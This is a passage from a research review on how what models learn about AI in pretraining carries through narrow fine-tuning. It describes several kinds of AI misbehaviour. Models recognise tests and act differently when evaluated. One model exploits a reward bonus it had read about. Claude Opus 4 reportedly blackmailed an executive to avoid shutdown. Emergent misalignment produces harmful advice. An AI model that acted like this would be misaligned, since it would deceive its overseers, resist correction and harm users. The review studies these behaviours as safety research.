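There is very little evidence of this kind for specialized models. Bai and colleagues tested only general models, as did Krishna and Jain. UI-TARS gave the name of one company, which shows almost nothing about its other knowledge.

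A direct test would be to ask a specialist and its parent the same questions about who makes well-known models, how companies train them and what checks they run before release. None of the questions would be about the model itself, because identity training could supply those answers. A wrong answer about who made another company's model could still be a side effect of identity training, as in Tülu 3. Questions about how companies test and monitor their models would mostly avoid this problem, and they are closer to the knowledge that matters for Drexler's argument about collusion. If the specialist did worse than its parent on these questions, researchers would need a recovery test to tell whether it had lost the knowledge or only the habit of answering such questions.

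## Recognizing tests and describing one's own training

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability can behave differently in tests, which makes their results misleading. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. If narrow fine-tuning removed this ability, tests of specialized models would be easier to trust.

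### A distinction already present in base models

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the ability in the activations of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each layer, they averaged the difference in activations at the last token:

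v = average of (h_user − h_evaluator)

They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along v. A low score means the model processes the prompt more like the evaluator prompts.

The new prompts were 100 real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The researchers measured the separation with AUROC, which is the share of all possible pairs of one request and one benchmark prompt in which the benchmark prompt gets the more test-like score. Random scores give about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Picking the best layer inflates these figures somewhat, and in one model, Nemotron, the signal at the last token appeared only in the earliest layers.

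Two of the six models belong to the Olmo 3 family, whose developer also released checkpoints from earlier stages of training. The base models could already separate the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation, which then stayed about the same through preference optimization and reasoning training. The direction v followed the same pattern, with a cosine similarity between the base model and the later stages of 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, and at least 0.998 among the later stages. The distinction seems to come from pretraining, and later training didn't remove it. But all of that training was meant to produce a general assistant, so we can't infer from these results what training only on insurance claims would do.

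### How often models mention a test

The models rarely wrote that they might be in a test. Heidari and colleagues collected three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 grade them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks someone is evaluating it). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs got 0, and nearly all the rest got 1, the grade for weak or ambiguous hints. The table gives the share graded above 0.

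| Stage | Olmo 3 7B (%) | Olmo 3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Preference optimization | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning training | 3.2 | 6.1 |

These rates depend heavily on the grading instructions. On a looser 0–100 scale, 57–67% of the outputs from the later Olmo stages scored above zero. The researchers read 80 outputs that had scored 0 on the first scale and at least 75 on the second, and only four of them explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role the prompt had assigned.

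A prompt's position along the direction v barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. But when the researchers pushed Qwen3-8B's activations towards the evaluator side, its average grade rose by up to 1.5 points. So the direction can affect what a model writes, though it normally has little visible effect.

Models may also learn to mention tests by copying. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) followed the 32B model on 444 safety prompts. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation. The rate rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference optimization and rose again during reinforcement learning. On safety prompts that appeared in the data for both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, 21% of the supervised responses mentioned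 a test, compared with 8% of the preferred responses. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the supervised responses, so OLMo may have picked up the habit from them, much as other models picked up the claim that OpenAI made them. Copying doesn't explain the later rise, because reinforcement learning supplies no responses to copy. Anthropic saw a similar rise during the training of Claude Opus 4.5, according to its system card, as quoted in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

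An insurer's training examples would presumably never mention AI evaluations, so a claims model fine-tuned on them would probably stop mentioning evaluations too, whether or not it could still recognize one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats what models write as a lower bound on their awareness of being evaluated. Models that don't reason before answering mention evaluation less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

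### Recognizing a test or recognizing its format

Benchmark questions often have lettered options and rigid templates, and ordinary requests usually don't, so a probe could separate the two by layout alone. Devbunova (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* by having another model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. Devbunova trained one probe on standard benchmark questions and ordinary chat, and a second on tests and ordinary requests in both formats. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests.

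| Prompts | Standard probe (%) | Probe trained on both formats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test items in conversational form | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary requests | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format. The second probe's success suggests that the activations also contain a better sign of a test than format, but the conversational test items were opening lines from a single set of dialogues. Such lines give little sign of being from a test, so the probe may have learned to recognize that set of dialogues.

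The objection is weaker against Heidari and colleagues, who calculated v from prompts matched in style and length. It still applies because they tested v on MASK and WildChat prompts, which differ in topic, style and length. A direction related to evaluators could also respond to some of those differences.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) examined the objection in 37 open models. The models first classified chat transcripts as tests or ordinary use. The best AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, where format no longer reveals the answer, the best was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. The models evidently recognized tests mostly by their format.

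The models' activations were more reliable than their answers. When the researchers reworded a set of questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight, Gemma's accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98. The probe could have relied on the questions' subject, though, since rewording leaves that unchanged. Changing the activations gives better evidence that models use the information. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards "evaluation" in three layers made it comply with harmful requests more often, which is the opposite of what a model trying to look safe in tests would do. Pushing them towards "deployment" made it comply less often. Both changes were about 7.5 percentage points, and random pushes had no such effect.

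Larger models may rely less on format to recognize tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In models of around 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and roughly 35% of the reasons involved recognizing a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. Recognizing a benchmark by name requires the kind of knowledge about AI that a model gets from pretraining. But stated reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer, and the study tested general models rather than specialized ones.

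### Acting on facts from training documents

Knowledge of how companies run tests matters more if a model acts on it without a reminder in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this with invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. After GPT-3 had trained on 300 paraphrases of each chatbot's description, it behaved like the right chatbot 17% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine one document saying that the company made Pangolin with another saying that Pangolin spoke German. The best model succeeded 9% of the time. Even small models could recall the descriptions when asked, so acting on them was the harder part.

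In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model first read the same kind of documents and then learned by reinforcement to write film reviews. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German, but the reward was

R = sentiment + 10 × (1 if the reply is in German, otherwise 0)

where sentiment ran from 0 to 1. Models that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the bonus and levelled off at a reward of about 0.94. Models that had read about it were answering in German 88% of the time after 500 updates, with an average reward of 9.16.

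A fact that a model has only read about can therefore change what it learns from later, narrower training. If an insurer used an automatic scorer to reward its claims model, and the model remembered reading about a weakness in such scorers, it might learn to exploit that weakness sooner. But Berglund and colleagues taught the facts about Pangolin shortly before the test, in hundreds of versions, so their experiments don't show whether facts from pretraining would survive specialization well enough to be used this way.

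### Describing a newly trained habit

Fine-tuning can also give a model new habits that it may be able to describe. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices, write insecure code or steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word. The training included no descriptions of these habits. The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that matched the trained habit.

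| Habit | Model | Rank-1 adapter, one layer (%) | Rank-32 adapters, all layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85 | 82 |
| Secret word "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66 | 72 |
| Secret word "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56 | 68 |

A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, worked almost as well as much larger adapters. Adding a single fixed vector to the activations worked about equally well.

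This simplicity means that the models' descriptions of themselves may not come from self-knowledge. A vector that pushes every output towards risk would make a model choose risky bets and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, much as the baking model in Minder and colleagues' study brought up cakes when asked for a joke. The vectors for risk and insecure code were also nearly unrelated, so the models didn't seem to be using a general ability to inspect themselves.

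All the models had already been instruction-tuned, and they could still answer questions about themselves after a very small change to their weights. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder, was already a specialist in code, which is a little evidence that specialists can describe their own behaviour, but the study didn't compare it with the general model it was built from. The habits were also new, so a model could describe them correctly without remembering anything it read about AI in pretraining.

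Narrow training can also make a model worse at describing itself. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, used low-rank adapters to train Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. When asked what it would cook with, the original model left out all five for 4% of dishes, and the trained versions did so for about 90%. But when asked which usual ingredients it would avoid in a dish, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, when it did not have this habit, 0.16 after supervised training and 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

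The training also suppressed ordinary knowledge about food. When asked what a professional chef would typically use, the original model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes. This fell to 36% after supervised training and 14% after reinforcement learning, which penalized the ingredients' names in any context. Agarwal didn't try to recover the knowledge by retraining, so the model may still have it.

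The model still had some access to its habit, though it couldn't name it. Its lists of ingredients it would use predicted whether each of the five ingredients would appear in its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Differences in the questions may explain much of the difference from Bozoukov and colleagues' results. Their models could describe a habit with a word that training had probably made more likely, while Agarwal's model had to write the words that training had taught it to avoid.

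### The missing comparison with specialists

No published study seems to measure the situational knowledge of a medical, coding or other specialized model before and after its narrow training. Harmon and colleagues compared code and mathematics models with their base models, but on tests of general abilities. The nearest attempt is *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning models to flatter users increases evaluation awareness. It also includes models fine-tuned on insecure code. However, the researchers first used invented documents to teach the models to associate tests with type hints (optional labels in Python code), then treated type hints in the models' code as the sign of awareness. This measures a newly taught association, which a model could lose while keeping everything it had learned about testing in pretraining, or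 the reverse.

Results from general instruction tuning are a poor guide to the effects of specialized fine-tuning, because instruction tuning often teaches a model about itself, while training on something like insurance claims doesn't. *Me, Myself, and AI*, which introduced a widely used test of situational awareness, found that chat models outperformed their base models on that test but not on general knowledge. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised AUROC for recognizing tests by 0.05 to 0.17.

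The insurer could compare the claims model with its parent by training a probe for evaluation awareness on each. The training examples would need to be real claims and claims invented for testing, all in the same layout, because a claims model might treat any multiple-choice question as unusual.

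## How pretraining knowledge about AI shapes narrowly trained models

The knowledge a model keeps after specialized fine-tuning matters for safety mainly if it changes what the model does. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, recently learned facts about Pangolin did change the model's behavior. A claims model, however, would have learned most of what it knows about AI much earlier, in pretraining. To test the effect of that knowledge, researchers have to change the pretraining text and see how the resulting models behave.

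### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied the text about AI in their training data. For the first model, they removed documents that contained terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined words like "robot" with words like "dangerous". They replaced the removed documents, about 9% of the text, with others. They trained the second model on the unfiltered text. For the last two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Some of these documents were stories, and others imitated news articles, lectures or research papers.

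The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each offering two possible actions. In one question, the model was in charge of designing its successor and could either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The invented documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, which were drawn from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

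The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column shows the results for the same article questions after further training, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) | Article questions after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Left alone | 45 | 40 | 34 |
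| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Before further training, the good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so the 6-point difference could be chance.

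All four models then received the same further training, which consisted of more than two million conversations about many subjects, followed by preference optimization. The model trained on examples of good AI still made bad choices much less often than the unfiltered model. But the model trained on examples of bad AI also made fewer bad choices, 21% compared with 34% for the unfiltered model, so training on more text about bad AI doesn't always produce a worse assistant.

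Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may suppress bad behaviour more easily if a model was exposed to it early. In support of this, models given bad examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, or just after it, still chose badly 42–43% of the time after the same further training. However, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining had already improved sharply early in that last tenth, while it was still being trained on them, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

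Ordinary training without invented documents can also produce low rates of bad choices. The public model OLMo 2 7B chose badly in 8% of cases with the same prompt. The good examples clearly helped the models in this experiment, but developers may have other ways to get the same result.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation for a failure of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 monitored a fictional company's email and found that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude often resorted to blackmail. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, the company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says its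 models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never used blackmail in testing, whereas earlier ones sometimes did so up to 96% of the time. It credits documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs. This improvement is weak evidence about the cause, because good examples might suppress blackmail wherever it came from.

### Knowing the rules without following them

A model can also keep its knowledge but stop acting on it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes models that choose which ship to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. After some general instruction tuning, both versions learned the job from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and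 maximizing profit led to the same choice of ship.

When the researchers tested the models on cases where the two motives conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit version chose profit 92% of the time. The documents had determined what the models learned from ambiguous examples. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoured the opposite motive, the charter version followed the charter only 13% of the time and the profit version chose profit 46% of the time.

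After this training, the charter version could still recall the charter's clauses, and it stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. After reinforcement learning, a different model that reasons before answering sometimes quoted the charter but then chose profit. Tests of the models' knowledge or stated values would not have detected the change.

The documents had more influence on behavior that later training didn't cover. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents about the charter and 19% of the time if it hadn't. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

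This suggests that an insurer can't rely on what its claims model has read about well-behaved AI. If a small share of the training examples show valid claims being rejected to save money, the model might learn to reject them too, while still describing fair treatment of customers accurately. The charter was fictional, though, and the model had only recently learned about it, so values that appear throughout pretraining may be harder to override.

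In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that the timing of moral training matters. They inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of the documents used to pretrain models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on the reflections from the start followed the intended principles more closely, and made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, than models trained on them only at the end. Late exposure was enough to help the models resist harmful requests. The benefits shrank when the conversations used in later training didn't express the same character. Insurance claims presumably wouldn't express it either.

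### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to output a score for how good an answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. The usual method treats the difference between the two scores, r_A and r_B, as a prediction of that choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices more probable. The preference data can cover many subjects, but the task is narrow because the finished model only produces a number.

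In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked at how each model ranked words from a list developed by psychologists, some related to agency, such as "success" and "ability", and others to communion, such as "love" and "family".

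The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were about communion and none were about agency. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 were about agency. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't just favouring familiar words.

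To find the source of the difference, the researchers compared the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma assigned to the same words before anyone turned them into reward models. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions showed the same split. The researchers then compared the instruction-tuned models across all the tokens they shared. For a token with probability p in Gemma and q in Llama, they calculated

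score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The first factor keeps rare tokens from dominating. A token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger log ratio than one that rises from 10% to 50%, but both models would almost never write it. With the weighting, the rare token scores about 0.0000035 and the common one about 0.48. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

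The released reward models might also differ because of their preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

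Even that wasn't always enough, since a reward model built from Qwen still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

These experiments trace a narrow model's preferences back to pretraining more directly than any others in this area. They don't identify which text produced the preferences, and they test one-word answers, which are very different from the replies that reward models usually score. The preferences also aren't about AI. If the insurer used a reward model to train its claims model, the choice between Llama and Gemma as the reward model's base could influence the tone of the replies, whether or not the base model's pretraining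 text mentioned AI companies.

### Emergent misalignment and its control

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then responded to questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash.

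*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control from the original study. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect. The two datasets imply different authors, one who plants security holes without warning and one who helps a teacher.

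The control doesn't work equally well in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 1.8–5.2% of the answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, against 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a more sensitive measurement, in which the first update on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the first update on the educational version did.

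Reported rates also depend on the test. Usually another language model grades each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. In the original study, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. Domingues and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 3,202 items and used it on eight models and 13 flawed datasets. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. Models trained on the same requests with good answers showed almost no broad misalignment, so the flawed answers caused most of the effect. Models with the same overall rate could still behave very differently, with one more deceptive and another more abusive.

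### Predicting misalignment from the original model

If fine-tuning draws on something the model already contains, researchers should be able to find it before fine-tuning. In July 2026, Nadaf looked for it by generating answers with Qwen and then running each one back through the model under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. The answer's wording was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference in four unrelated fields and found that they overlapped far more than random directions would.

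Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. If the columns of a matrix U are the directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the activations h become

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The share of misaligned answers was 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0% with the directions removed. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share from 0% to as much as 45.4% while the answers stayed coherent.

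The model also failed to learn the narrow habit, which makes the drop to zero less impressive. Its score for giving bad advice in the trained field fell from 0.90 to 0, so it had no such habit to generalize. The random directions may also have been a weak control, since they probably carried much less of the model's normal activity. When Nadaf removed the original directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so the fine-tuned model evidently had other ways to produce bad answers.

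Nadaf's experiment also can't show whether the directions came from pretraining. Nadaf extracted them from an instruction-tuned model, and the instruction tuning may have created or strengthened them. Repeating the extraction on the base model could settle this, and Nadaf lists it as the most valuable measurement still to make.

In June 2026, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions would later get bad answers. They measured how strongly each question activated 150 random directions, then fitted a linear model to predict the fine-tuned model's score on that question. The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation between questions, whether the activations came from the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version.

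Some of this success may come from the subject of the question. A question about weapons tends to get more harmful answers than one about gardening, and a model's activations distinguish the two subjects easily. A more direct comparison found a weaker link. The pretrained and fine-tuned models' scores on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues add that different flawed datasets produced different patterns of bad answers from the same model, so the original model can't fully explain those patterns.

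### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character wrote the training data. Minder and colleagues summarize this view as the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and later training assembles an assistant from them. Bad advice in the training data is then evidence that the assistant is reckless or malicious, and such a character would presumably behave badly on other subjects too. This explains the effect of presenting insecure code as teaching material, because a good teacher could have written the same code.

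In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers about economics, with either a right-wing or a left-wing slant. The models' views on criminal justice and the environment shifted in the matching direction, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed within a point of the original. Fine-tuning on answers about musical taste had similar effects, although the answers mentioned no politicians or policies. Putting five examples in the original model's prompt shifted its views the same way, but less than fine-tuning did.

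The results don't all fit a consistent character. On prompts designed to draw out extreme views, the model trained on right-wing economics scored 0.28 out of 1 for hard-right content and 0.31 for hard-left content, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for the original model. A convinced conservative wouldn't become more willing to argue for the far left, so some of the change may be a general loss of caution when a question invites an extreme answer.

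The forgetting explanation predicts this kind of loss. Fine-tuning may wear away earlier safety training and expose behaviour learned in pretraining, as if the safety training were the kind of wrapper Jain and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues found that training on even the highest-rated answers from a chemistry forum made models less aligned, though the lowest-rated answers had a larger effect. Forgetting does not as easily explain why left-wing and right-wing data shift a model in opposite directions, or why Domingues and colleagues' models stayed almost unaffected after training on good answers.

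A third possibility is that broad misalignment is a by-product of optimization. Some of the weight changes that help a model write insecure code may also affect its other answers, without the model inferring anything about the author. Nadaf argues that this is not the full explanation, because the relevant directions existed before fine-tuning. But in the same study, the first update on harmless conversations pushed the model towards misaligned answers at least as strongly as the first update on insecure code did, so much of the early movement had nothing to do with bad intent.

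Whether a narrowly trained model misbehaves also depends on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that researchers first made misaligned and then trained on helpful, honest and harmless replies. These models did better on standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt set up a coding task. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) finds that even data that is appropriate in its original setting can lead to unsafe answers elsewhere. For example, a claims model that learns to discuss customers' medical records with staff might later reveal private details to strangers, even if it hasn't adopted a malicious character.

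The character explanation has the most trouble accounting for misalignment learned from data in which a person can see no sign of a bad author. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. Models trained on those sequences could become misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

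Domingues and colleagues consider the question unresolved, partly because supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and tests. The character explanation accounts best for the direction of the changes, while forgetting and by-products of optimization probably add to their size. These explanations don't give the insurer a reliable way to check its data by reading it. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI reads a dataset and predicts the failures that training on it will cause. Removing the examples the AI flagged usually improved results on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

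### How much depends on knowledge about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether emergent misalignment depends on what a model has read about AI. They fine-tuned four models, each pretrained differently, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection. Neither adding the good examples that had cut bad choices from 45% to 9% nor removing most text about AI prevented the misalignment.

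The bad answers suggest why. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the filtered model wrote that men should make most decisions in every area of life. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended absolute censorship. These answers resemble the views of human bigots and tyrants, and the filter had left plenty of text about such people in the training data. Nadaf's reckless speaker and Graham and colleagues' political identities don't require knowledge of AI either.

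This evidence is limited because the filtered model still knew something about AI. The filter deliberately left some basic knowledge in place, and all four models later trained on the same conversations with AI assistants. The researchers also didn't measure what each model knew about AI companies or safety tests. Still, detailed knowledge of that kind probably isn't essential to emergent misalignment, since removing most of its sources made no consistent difference.

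Knowledge about AI mattered much more when the question was about an AI's own situation, such as whether to accept a shutdown. Tice and colleagues also tried adding classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but these helped much less than documents about AIs facing decisions like those in the test. A general impression that AIs are nice was apparently not enough, although the novels also differed in other ways, such as having many more words about plot and scenery.

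So if the insurer trained its claims model on dishonest rejections, removing all text about AI from the model's pretraining data probably wouldn't stop the dishonesty from spreading to other subjects. That text could matter more if someone told the model that a newer system was about to replace it. The closest test of whether the text's influence survives specialized training used no flawed data. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and each model chose the bad action about as often as before. This training was narrower than the chat training, but the multiple-choice questions had the same format as the test, which may have helped the models keep their earlier answers.
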